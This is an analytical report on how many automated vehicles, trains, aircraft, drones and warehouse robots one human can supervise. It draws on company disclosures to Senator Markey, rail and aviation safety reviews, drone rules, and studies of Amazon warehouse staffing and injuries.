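Aurora did not disclose a ratio or how many specialists it has. It said they work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. That averages 42 hours a week, so Aurora needs four people for each post it staffs day and night. May Mobility, by contrast, gives its remote staff a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. A 12-hour shift may be manageable if trucks rarely need help, but people become less alert during long quiet stretches.

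One person could eventually supervise more driverless trucks than robotaxis, since long freeway trips have few junctions and no passengers to pick up. But stopping safely is harder for a truck, because one that can't reach the shoulder of a freeway is an immediate danger, while a robotaxi that stops on a side street is usually just a nuisance.

### What Markey asked and what the companies answered

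Senator Edward J. Markey sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. His office reported the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles needed help. Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas, and the only one where a large share of remote staff had no US driving licence.

The companies gave different reasons for withholding the request rate. Waymo called it a trade secret and argued that the number isn't "material" to judging its software, because its cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed. It added that requests per mile had fallen substantially, but gave no figures. May Mobility warned that companies measure requests differently, which makes comparisons misleading. Nuro replied that disclosing operational details could create security risks. Aurora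 wrote only that the frequency varies, and Tesla's letter did not address the question.

Motional came closest to showing whether requests for remote help fell. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6% were. This shows that the software improved at that task, but not whether the total number of requests fell, because a share can also shrink when other kinds of request increase.

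Some companies also gave Markey's staff figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator.

| Company | One-way latency, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 typically, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for US centres, 250 for the Philippines (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to operator, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given |

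Markey's staff consider this spread a serious risk, and cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that no study or federal standard has set a latency limit for remote assistance. Waymo argues that network quality matters more than distance, since its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's staff reply that latency from the Philippines is still two-thirds higher.

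Both points are right, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference when the agent takes several seconds to answer. If a pedestrian steps out while the agent is thinking, the car has to react by itself whatever the latency. Latency matters far more for Tesla, which gave no latency figure and is the only one of the seven companies whose operators can drive at 10 mph.

Aurora, Waymo and Zoox argue that their vehicles are safe without a timely answer from a remote agent, because the vehicles can pull over by themselves. Markey's staff object that this assumes the vehicle can always find somewhere safe to stop. This seems the stronger of their two worries, and it would apply even without latency if every agent were busy.

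Zoox is the only one of the seven to describe what it does when demand for help gets too high. It tracks how busy its remote staff are across its centres and can move sessions to another centre, bring in more people or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Only the last of these still works after the company has run out of staff.

### Why the request rate matters more than the ratio

A commentary in Human Progress concludes from Waymo's 70 agents that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. The numbers rule out remote driving, because one person can't steer 17 to 23 cars at once, but the cars could still request help often.

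Waymo's 340 miles per agent-hour would fit very different cars. The calculations below assume that an agent needs one minute for each answer.

| A human answers once every | Answers per agent-hour | Share of the agent's time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 57 | 94% |
| 10 miles | 34 | 57% |
| 50 miles | 7 | 11% |
| 500 miles | 0.7 | 1% |

All four rows give a ratio of 43. Shorter answers would allow even more frequent requests at the same ratio. Cruise's 2023 rate of one session every four to five miles would fit Waymo's staffing if each session took an agent less than about 40 seconds. Waymo's cars probably need help less often than Cruise's did, but Waymo's ratio doesn't prove that they do.

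The rows differ most in how large a surge in requests the team could handle. Agents who are busy 57% of the time fall behind if requests double, while agents who are busy 11% of the time could handle almost nine times as many. Without the request rate, nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of this spare capacity a rise from 43 to 64 would use.

Waymo and May Mobility are right that a raw count of help requests could mislead. A company whose cars request help early, as a precaution, would look worse than one whose cars request it only once they are stuck. Publishing the rate could also push companies to make their cars request help less often, which Koopman considers the more dangerous fault. These are reasons to publish more detail, because requests per mile would be much more informative alongside the share that a human answered, the average time per answer and the longest waits.

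California already collects data on "stoppage events", which its utilities commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside assistance. Waymo objects that an expert would have to review each stop to tell for certain whether the car needed help, and that ordinary congestion inflates the count. The company treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential, although it voluntarily released the count for the day of the blackout.

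### What the law requires

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, does not limit how many vehicles' requests one technical supervisor may answer. A 2022 ordinance specifies technical qualifications for the job instead, so it is mainly the company that decides how many vehicles each supervisor handles. Since December 2025, a separate regulation has allowed remote driving on a trial basis.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates licensed operators for vehicles with no responsible person on board. These operators must detect and respond to problems during a journey. The Act does not set a ratio of vehicles to staff, but a fleet operator would presumably have to show that it has enough staff for those duties. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

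In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport published guidance that let fully driverless taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas, with the city government's consent. Each officer could supervise at most three vehicles. Human Progress reports that the requirement has since loosened, and attributes the requirement partly to worries about taxi drivers' jobs.

WeRide's claim of 40 vehicles per person is hard to reconcile with a limit of 3. The looser rules may explain the difference, or WeRide may be counting "remote assistants", who answer requests, while the guidance's limit applied to "safety officers", who have a duty to supervise. If a company employs both, its ratio depends on which group it counts.

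California's April 2026 rules cover the training of remote staff but don't set a ratio of vehicles to remote staff. They limit that ratio only indirectly, through a 30-second deadline for answering emergency officials.

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, as Senator Edward J. Markey's office points out. Federal regulators have influenced the practice in one special case, Zoox's exemption from vehicle rules, which expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting conditions. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The bill doesn't appear to set a ratio of vehicles to remote assistants, though a good safety case would have to explain what happens when no assistant is free.

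Of these five sets of rules, only China's set a numerical limit on how many cars one person could supervise. The main advantage of that limit, three cars, is that an inspector can check it by counting desks. But it is the same whether a car asks for help every ten minutes or once a month. A limit on waiting time would account for this difference, because a company whose cars need help less often could meet it with fewer people. California's 30-second deadline is a limit of this kind, but it covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from the cars.

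## Trains, airliners and delivery drones: operating records and safety reviews

Lille's metro has carried passengers without drivers since 1983. Most US freight trains still need two people on board, and airliners need two pilots, yet one person can supervise dozens of delivery drones. These differences depend partly on what the machines can do, but at least as much on whether they can stop safely and what is around them when they stop.

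### Metros with nobody on board

Railway engineers sort metro lines into grades of automation, according to what people still do on the train.

| Grade | What the train does by itself | Who is on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal | A driver, who does everything else |
| 2 | Drives from one station to the next | A driver, who starts it, works the doors and takes over after a fault |
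| 3 | Starts and drives without anyone in the cab | An attendant, who may work the doors and helps in emergencies |
| 4 | Everything, including the doors | Nobody, unless the operator chooses to send staff |

London's Victoria line opened at grade 2 in 1968, and the city's Docklands Light Railway has run at grade 3 since 1987. Paris finished converting Line 1 to grade 4 in 2012, after the line had run with drivers for more than a century. According to UITP, the international public transport association, the total length of the world's grade 4 lines passed 1,000 kilometres in 2018.

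At grade 4, supervision moves to a control room. According to published descriptions, Copenhagen's control room had at least four people in it at any time before the network expanded in 2019. Two watched the trains, one handled passenger information, and one looked after the power supply and other equipment. The fleet had 34 trains, so there were at most 8.5 trains per person in the room, or 17 per person watching trains. Stewards also travelled around the network to help passengers and check tickets, so the number of trains per employee was far lower.

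The people in a metro control room change the service when a train breaks down, answer passengers' emergency calls, watch cameras, cut the power if someone is on the track, and send staff to a train that can't move. They seldom drive the trains themselves.

They can supervise so many trains because the signalling handles the time-critical tasks automatically. It sets how far each train may go, and the train brakes before it reaches that point. If a train loses contact with the signalling, it stops, and the signalling keeps the trains behind it at a distance. Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep nearly everyone off the track. Instead of platform doors, some lines have sensors that stop the trains if someone falls onto the track.

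Stopping is close to an ideal safe response for a metro train, but passengers stuck in a hot tunnel may force the doors and walk along the track. Controllers then have to stop other trains and cut the power. One failed train can also hold up a whole line, leaving the same few controllers to reassure passengers on a dozen trains.

Serious accidents on these lines have been rare. In Osaka in 1993, an automatic train failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the barrier, injuring about 200 people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a train that staff were driving manually after a fault collided head-on with an automatic one, injuring more than 200. The second accident is more relevant to supervision ratios because it happened after a person had taken over and was driving without part of the automatic protection.

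Driverless metro lines still need staff. Judith Cohen and colleagues at Imperial College London compared metro lines in 2015 and found that running trains unattended could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. Lines that kept more people in stations saved less.

### Freight trains and the two-person crew

The average US freight crew also shrank, from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). That raised the ratio from 0.2 trains per crew member to 0.5. A few railroads have since moved to one-person crews, a ratio of 1.

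In a crew of two, the engineer drives. The conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. A system called Positive Train Control can now stop a train before it has certain kinds of collision, takes a curve too fast, or enters a work zone or a wrongly set switch. But the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) listed eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system doesn't perform. A person still has to set hand brakes and walk back along a train nearly three miles long to find a fault.

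Freight lines also lack a metro's fences, and they cross roads, where a stopped train can block an ambulance. A former engineer told the FRA about a small child on the track who didn't react to the horn or bell. His conductor ran out onto the front of the engine and waved the child away.

Stopping isn't always safe for a freight train either. In July 2013, the only crew member of an oil train parked it on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and left for the night. The brakes failed to hold, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. The disaster led the FRA to review crew sizes the following month, though Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented it.

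The FRA proposed a two-person rule in 2016, dropped it in 2019 and finally adopted one in April 2024. Under that rule, trains need at least two crew members on board by default, but there are several ways around it:

- Smaller railroads that had already used one-person crews for two years may carry on, even with hazardous cargo, if they notify the FRA and follow certain safety rules.
- Smaller railroads may start using one-person crews for trains without hazardous cargo in the same way.
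- The largest railroads, and others that want to start carrying hazardous cargo with one person, must first show the FRA that this would be at least as safe as using two.

A one-person crew operating under the notification route must also have an alerter, which sounds an alarm and then stops the train if the engineer does nothing for too long. The rule doesn't apply to trains that someone drives by remote control.

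### What the accident data show about crew size

The FRA dropped the rule in 2019, saying its accident data didn't show one-person crews to be less safe. Opponents of the rule still make this argument. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns against regulation of this kind, maintains in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely.

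The data don't show that one person is as safe as two, either. Suppose two-person trains have one serious accident every 10 million miles, and one-person trains have 50% more. After each type had run 20 million miles, we would expect two accidents on two-person trains and three on one-person trains. But about one time in four, the two-person trains would have more accidents by chance. Railroads would have to run one-person trains for a very long distance before the difference became clear.

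The FRA's own numbers are not much better evidence. It pointed out that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. But most trains had two-person crews throughout, so one-person crews can't explain the rise. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented from the ruling, objected that the FRA had not linked these accidents to crew size. The accounts of conductors who prevented a disaster are better evidence that a second person can help, but they don't show how often this happens or whether a conductor in a truck could do the same for several trains.

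The court upheld the rule on 11 August 2026 by two votes to one. It held that an agency may act before it has statistical proof, because otherwise it would have to wait for enough one-person trains to crash. The ruling does not settle whether one-person trains are more dangerous. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* (the headline is wrong, since the court rejected the challenge) reports that Branch also thought the FRA had neglected the costs. In September, rail industry groups asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

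Long, heavy freight trains can run without crews. The mining company Rio Tinto has run iron-ore trains with nobody on board in Western Australia since 2018, supervising them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. But it owns the line, which crosses very sparsely populated country, whereas US freight trains pass through towns.

### Airliners and the second pilot

An airliner can't stop until it has landed. In the early 1950s, a long-distance airliner could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment replaced the last two. Computers then took over much of the flight engineer's work, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners. The number of aircraft per cockpit crew member rose from 0.2 to 0.5 over about three decades.

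Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that two can always be at the controls, and the proposal is meant to reduce how many are needed. A more distant idea, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot on the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study both.

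For the first proposal, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared flights with one and two pilots at the controls in scenarios such as fire, bad weather, a sick passenger and an uncommanded change in speed. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two experiments in realistic simulators. They used an Airbus A320 simulator to test fatigue, boredom and waking up, and an A350 simulator to test normal flight and failures. The period with one pilot at the controls lasted 150 minutes, including the time the sleeping pilot needed to wake up and catch up.

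Pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls. European rules let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then require 20 minutes of recovery before that pilot takes over the controls. The proposal would make these periods much longer and a normal part of the flight.

If a lone pilot is incapacitated, nobody is in charge. Periodic medical examinations can't predict more than half of these events. In one simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a fellow pilot was incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues looked at cameras, eye trackers and heart and brain sensors, and found none that could match a second pilot, who can also see someone sweating or ask if they feel well. Software that looks for strange commands would be slow to detect incapacity during cruise, when the pilot may not need to give any commands for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot regularly,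 but they would probably notice later than a second pilot would.

**Fatigue and waking up.** Pilots flying alone found the workload comfortable or lower, but reported being bored throughout. This underload occurs when nobody else is there to notice a pilot nodding off. The second pilot can't help immediately after being woken, because grogginess, which researchers call sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes, during which an airliner covers roughly 500 kilometres.

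In the simulator, crews dealt with an engine fire about as well when it interrupted a period with one pilot flying alone as when it didn't. The researchers found no effect of sleep inertia on performance, but the experiment had few participants and could easily have missed an effect. Crews reported difficulty working together again after the interruption. Many pilots found it unrealistic to wait for a fixed recovery period in an emergency, especially if the one who had just woken up was the captain.

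**Cross-checking.** Pilots normally check each other's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew caught it only after the resting pilot returned. Software can check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no adequate replacement for the other checks.

The pilot flying alone would also have to stay strapped in for the whole period, but healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, and some need to go more often. If the pilot flying has to leave for the toilet, the other pilot may still be half asleep.

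Rutten and colleagues concluded that flying with one pilot during the cruise could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two. This isn't quite a finding that it is less safe, because the manufacturers had not supplied details of several planned systems and the researchers couldn't judge how well those would work. But for EASA's purposes the manufacturers have to demonstrate equal safety, and they can't do that with systems they haven't disclosed.

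In June 2025, EASA paused its work towards allowing the proposal. The trade magazine AIN (2025) noted that this was no surprise, since EASA had written in January that cockpits would need to change first. Before reconsidering, EASA wants systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, as well as automatic safety backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

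Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the missing pilot. AFM (2025) reported in July that Airbus was expected to continue its research. Pilots' unions doubt that the effort will succeed. In a paper for the UN's aviation agency, the pilots' federation IFALPA questions whether anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, which affects pilots' jobs and manufacturers' sales.

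The savings are also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected no clear economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of plans to do so.

A system that could land an airliner without a pilot would change the argument by giving the aircraft something like a safe stop. Garmin's Autoland has been able to land some small aircraft without a pilot since 2020. Until airliners have an equivalent that regulators trust, losing the only alert pilot is an emergency with no good way to wait for help.

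### Delivery drones

The basic US rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, dates from 2016. It allows each remote pilot to fly only one drone at a time and requires someone to keep it in sight. Most operators need an individual waiver to fly out of sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. They can also ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to fly several drones per pilot.

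Light shows have the highest ratios. In 2018, Intel flew 2,018 drones together in California and said that a single pilot was in charge. That is about eleven times the larger OFFSET figure, but the drones only had to follow a script over an area the organisers could keep clear. A mistake in such a script can affect many drones at once. In December 2024, several drones fell during a show in Orlando, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. Federal investigators reported errors in how the operator set up the flight paths.

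Delivery drones fly over streets and houses, and the approved ratios are much lower. According to press reports from around 2024, each pilot at Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, was allowed to supervise up to 32 drones. That is a maximum, so pilots may usually supervise far fewer.

The FAA still approves many long-distance flights one company at a time. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency authorised Skyways to fly a cargo drone from Louisiana to an offshore Shell platform. An approval like this, for a single route over a pipeline and open water, is weak evidence of how many drones one person could supervise over a suburb.

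### What one person does with 30 drones in the air

Software chooses each route, keeps the drones apart, checks their batteries and lowers the parcels. The person watches the weather and nearby air traffic, decides whether flights may start, and responds when the software reports a problem. In an emergency, the person can typically order a drone to return, wait or land, without steering it.

Suppose 30 drones each make four ten-minute flights an hour, and one flight in 50 needs a minute of the operator's attention. Those 120 flights would require about 2.4 minutes of work an hour. At that rate, the fan-out formula would allow hundreds of drones per person. The operator's main problem on a calm day would be staying alert.

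In a storm, strong gusts can reach all the drones within minutes, and if each needs a separate one-minute decision, the last one waits half an hour. A small delivery drone may not have that much battery left. A single command that brings the whole fleet home avoids this queue, but the drones then have to queue to land. If only five of 20 drones in the air can land at once and each takes a minute, the last five land in the fourth minute. The drones need enough reserve battery for that wait, however many operators the company employs.

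If a delivery company sees a storm coming and stops launching, drones on ten-minute flights will all have landed ten minutes later. An airliner over the Atlantic can't land that quickly. Short flights therefore let the company avoid having many drones need a supervisor's attention at once, at the expense of interrupted deliveries, provided that the forecast is good and someone acts on it in time. Radio or satellite-navigation failures are harder to manage because they may come without warning and affect drones that are already flying.

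### The FAA's unfinished rule

In August 2025, the FAA published a proposed set of rules, Part 108, that would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The rules would replace each flight's remote pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for all of the company's flying, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and step in if necessary. For companies with the simpler type of delivery permit, the proposal would set a limit of 100 active drones per company, rather than per person.

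The FAA proposed giving drones priority in many cases over crewed planes that don't broadcast their position electronically. The most disputed part of the proposal is which aircraft must give way when a drone meets a crewed plane at low altitude, according to DroneXL (2026). This rule affects how many drones one person can supervise, because a person with 30 drones can't look out for planes around each of them. Either the drones must detect planes themselves or the planes' pilots must avoid the drones, and it is very difficult to see a small drone from a cockpit in time.

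The FAA missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 that a presidential order had set for the final rule. It sent its final version to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, days before a new deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Operators therefore still needed waivers or individual approvals to fly this way, and the FAA could still have changed how the proposal treated fleets and staff.

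### From closed tracks to open streets

Long operating records are good evidence about rare events, which short experiments miss. If a metro runs for 30 million train-hours without a particular kind of accident, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 10 million hours. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of hours.)

But the calculation holds only if conditions stay the same. A metro train runs on the same track for decades, and the railway controls who can enter. A robotaxi company adds cities, drives in new weather and updates its software every few weeks. If most of its first 30 million hours were in sunny suburbs, they might be a poor guide to the next million.

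Metro ratios also depend on equipment that streets don't have. If a robotaxi stops in a lane, no signalling system holds back the traffic behind it, and no fence keeps pedestrians away. Copenhagen's ratio of 17 trains to each person watching them is therefore poor evidence that one person could supervise 17 cars.

Even rail accident records are hard to use for comparing crew sizes. The railroads and the FRA argued for a decade about one-person crews, using accident reports that recorded how many people were on the train but not how many were in the controlling cab. In 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FRA to add that number to the form. A robotaxi regulator could avoid the same gap by recording, for every crash and every long stop, how many vehicles the operator was supervising and whether the vehicle had been waiting for the operator's answer.

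## Warehouse and factory robots: staffing records and workplace studies

A warehouse owner can close off a floor even more completely than a metro closes off its track, so warehouse robots are good candidates for a very high supervision ratio. But most of the figures companies publish give robots per employee rather than robots per supervisor.

### Amazon's robots and staff

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 for $775 million, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Kiva's robots were low and wheeled, and they drove under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a worker. Amazon has since added other types, and it announced its millionth robot on 1 July 2025 (Francis, 2025, *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot*).

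The robot counts below are Amazon's own rounded figures. The staff counts come from its annual reports and cover all employees worldwide at the end of the year.

| Date of robot count | Robots | Employees | Robots per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | 15,000 | 154,100 (2014) | 0.10 |
| 2019 | 200,000 | 798,000 (2019) | 0.25 |
| 2023 | 750,000 | 1,525,000 (2023) | 0.49 |
| July 2025 | 1,000,000 | 1,556,000 (2024) | 0.64 |

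GeekWire put the number of warehouse staff at about 1.2 million in 2025, which gives 0.83 robots per warehouse worker.

None of these figures measures supervision, because most of the employees pick, pack and load goods, or work in offices. For example, a warehouse might have 2,000 robots, 1,000 pickers and packers on shift, and 8 technicians who look after the robots. That is about 2 robots per worker and 250 per technician. If the company hires another 1,000 pickers for Christmas, the number of robots per worker drops to about 1, but the technicians have at least as much to do.

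Amazon reports that the advanced robotics at its newer site in Shreveport, Louisiana, require 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Amazon doesn't seem to have published how many robots each technician is responsible for.

### Why wheeled robots need so little supervision

On a Kiva-style floor, a fence keeps everyone out and the robots navigate by markers on the ground. Central software tracks every robot and routes it around the others. In 2025, Amazon added an AI model called DeepFleet to coordinate this traffic, and expected it to cut the robots' travel time by 10%.

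The robots therefore rarely face a scene they can't interpret. If one finds a dropped item in its way or develops a fault, it can stop while the software sends the others around it. Stopping is safe and only delays work until a technician comes in to clear the problem.

If each robot needs ten minutes of a technician's time every 200 hours (12,000 minutes), the fan-out formula from Olsen and Goodrich gives 12,000/10 + 1, or about 1,200 robots per technician. The practical limit would be lower, since technicians have to walk to the robots and several robots can fail close together. A software crash could stop the whole floor at once, but the robots could wait safely, and a single restart might fix them all.

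Some of Amazon's newer robots work without fences. Proteus moves heavy carts through areas where employees walk and has to detect people by itself, so staffing ratios from fenced floors may not apply to it.

### Robot arms that ask for help

Robot arms that pick parcels from a mixed pile need help more often, because the parcels vary widely. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, sells software for these arms and a remote help service. When the software's confidence in a pick is too low, it sends an image to a remote worker, whom the company calls a "crew chief". The worker indicates which parcel to take next or reports that the container is empty.

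Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief* claims that one person can control "20 or more robots" at once. Port San Antonio (2020), the business campus where the company was based, put the number at "dozens". Both claims are promotional, and independent researchers don't seem to have published a ratio for these robot arms.

The claim of 20 arms per person is believable, though. Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, told Robotics 24/7 in April 2024 that each answer takes about six seconds and that each arm has to make at least 25 picks a minute. At that rate, 20 arms would make 30,000 picks an hour, and one person could answer at most 600 requests an hour. One person can therefore keep up if fewer than 1 pick in 50 needs help. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the operator has three minutes of work an hour and could take on many more arms.

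The company's ratio leaves out people on site. If an arm picks up two parcels by mistake, one version of the system sends them to a reject bin, and a warehouse employee sorts them out by hand.

An earlier company, Kindred, disclosed less about its numbers. In 2017, six "pilots" in Toronto remotely operated its sorting arms at a Gap warehouse, according to *Warehouse robot startup Kindred signs up the Gap* (Statt, 2017). A co-founder told Fortune (2017) only that there were "a few" robots. If all six pilots worked at the same time, there could have been one robot or fewer per pilot.

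Kindred expected to need fewer pilots over time. It told MIT Technology Review that the job was temporary, and pilots spent one to two hours a day on other projects to prepare for new roles. But Nieves thinks a warehouse will always need a human in the loop. Because products and packaging keep changing, he expects that a fully trained system would work for only "about two days" if left alone. He adds that if a box bursts open, a robot might learn to pick up the spilled items one by one and put them on a conveyor that can handle only parcels.

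Nieves sells remote help, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His reasons also support having someone available for unusual cases more than they support any particular ratio. He expects each person to supervise more arms as the software learns from past answers.

### Two people and twelve learning arms

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which two people supervised twelve robot arms, or six each, as of July 2026. Like Fleet-DAgger, the system retrained the robots' shared software on what people did when they took over.

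One of the two people, the "floor operator", walked among the arms and watched them. When an arm was about to fail, the floor operator pressed a key on a portable keyboard to interrupt it and alert the other person, the "teleoperator". The teleoperator stayed in one place with a virtual-reality headset, saw through that arm's cameras and controlled the arm to correct the problem. Software trained on the floor operator's earlier decisions could also request a takeover. After an attempt, the floor operator put the objects back for the next one.

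With this division, the teleoperator never had to walk between arms or tidy up. It also reduced staff training, because learning to move an arm carefully and consistently enough to produce good training data can take weeks or months, and the floor operator didn't need that skill.

The arms did four laboratory chores:

- putting a beaker in a refrigerator;
- loading a small tray of samples into a machine that reads it;
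- moving four test tubes between racks;
- putting a magnetic stir bar in a beaker and the beaker on a stirrer.

An attempt failed if it ran past a time limit of one to just over three minutes, or if the arm dropped the beaker, the tray or a tube, or spilled liquid.

In each round of training, Zhai and colleagues made two new versions of the software from the same starting point, using the same number of human rescues for each. One version also learned from the arms' own attempts, after a separate AI model had removed the idle stretches and mistakes. The stirring task had one round and the others had two. The table gives the results after the last round.

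| Task | Success before training | Rescues only | Rescues and selected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Sample tray | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Test tubes | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% |

Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each test had about 20 attempts. A difference of a few successes could easily be luck in any one test. But the version trained with the arms' own attempts did better in all seven comparisons across the two rounds, so the extra data probably helped.

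However, both versions of the experiment used the same two people and twelve arms, so it didn't test the staffing. Nobody tried one person, three people or two people who shared both jobs.

The twelve supervised arms also can't all have been working continuously. Zhai and colleagues report that successful refrigerator attempts rose from 10 to 42 an hour, but one arm would achieve that rate if it started each attempt as soon as the last one ended. If all twelve arms worked that way, one would finish about every six seconds. A single floor operator couldn't reset the objects that fast, let alone watch the other arms, so the arms must have spent a lot of time waiting or taken turns.

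It isn't clear whether the arms needed fewer interventions as they learned, because Zhai and colleagues don't report how often people stepped in per hour or per attempt. Between the first and second rounds, the number of rescues used for training rose from 201 to 242 for the refrigerator, but fell from 168 to 134 for the sample tray and from 352 to 300 for the test tubes. These counts depend on how much data the team chose to collect. The floor operator also deliberately set up situations in which the arms often failed, which would make rescues more frequent even as the software improved.

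The higher success rates suggest that the arms would need less help in ordinary work. But even at a 90% success rate, one attempt in ten fails. A laboratory that wanted each person to supervise more arms would also need a replacement for manual resetting.

### Who is behind a humanoid robot

Little is known about how many people operate humanoid robots remotely. After Tesla showed its Optimus robots at a public event in October 2024, Bloomberg reported that people had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions. A year later, the company 1X started taking orders for a home robot called Neo and said its staff could remotely control the robot for chores it hadn't learned. Neither company appears to have published how many robots it has per operator.

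A humanoid is harder to leave waiting than a wheeled robot because it can fall over. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, explain that the robot has to make its own balance corrections, because a delayed command could make it fall. A remote person can help with planning, where a delay matters less. Their survey lists accountable human oversight of connected humanoids as an unsolved problem, even though manufacturers are preparing for mass production.

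### Injuries and the pace of work

Robots also change the jobs of people who don't supervise them. In a robotic warehouse, a picker stands in one place while robots bring the shelves, and can handle many more items than a picker who walks to the shelves in a traditional warehouse. Carrier Management (2020), citing the investigative outlet Reveal, gives targets of about 100 items an hour at Amazon's traditional warehouses and up to 400 at its robotic ones.

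*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) is the most careful study of how this affects injuries. It covers more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Its "triple-difference" design compares how gaps in injury rates between groups change, which helps to remove the effect of other differences between warehouses.

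George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports 40% fewer severe injuries with robots but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, made people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but not to missed work. At these rates, a warehouse that would have 100 injuries of each kind without robots would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries with them, raising the total from 200 to 237.

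Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace. The rise was sharpest at busy times such as Prime Day. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some described burnout or "zoning out" from the repetition.

Other comparisons seem to contradict these results:

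| Who supplied the figure | Years | Injuries counted | Robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | serious | 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions | 2019 | serious | 54% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | all recordable | 15% lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | time away from work | 18% lower |

Reveal's figure comes from Engadget, the unions' from OnLabor and Amazon's from Retail Brew (2023).

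Different definitions of a serious injury explain part of the disagreement. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or job restrictions, according to Techyes. Ravindran and colleagues would class many injuries that led to restrictions as non-severe. But given their percentages, Reveal's total would rise by 50% only if injuries leading to restrictions were more than three times as common as those leading to days off. The rest of the gap probably comes from comparing different warehouses, because Amazon's traditional sites often handle bulkier goods. Amazon's own figures have the same weakness and cover a later year.

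Managers set the pace of work, so a company could install robots and still set lower targets. Leif Jentoft, a co-founder of the robot-arm company RightHand Robotics, told Supply Chain Dive that the pressure comes from customers' demand for fast delivery, and that robots can meet that demand without putting the pressure on workers. This is possible, but the higher targets at Amazon's robotic sites suggest that robots don't automatically reduce the pressure on workers.

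### Going in to clear a fault

Technicians who enter the robots' area face a different risk, that of being injured by a robot. According to an overview by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, many robot accidents happen during non-routine work such as maintenance, testing and setup. *Robotics*, OSHA's list of safety guidance, includes the case of a worker who went in to do maintenance and was pinned between a robot and a steel pole.

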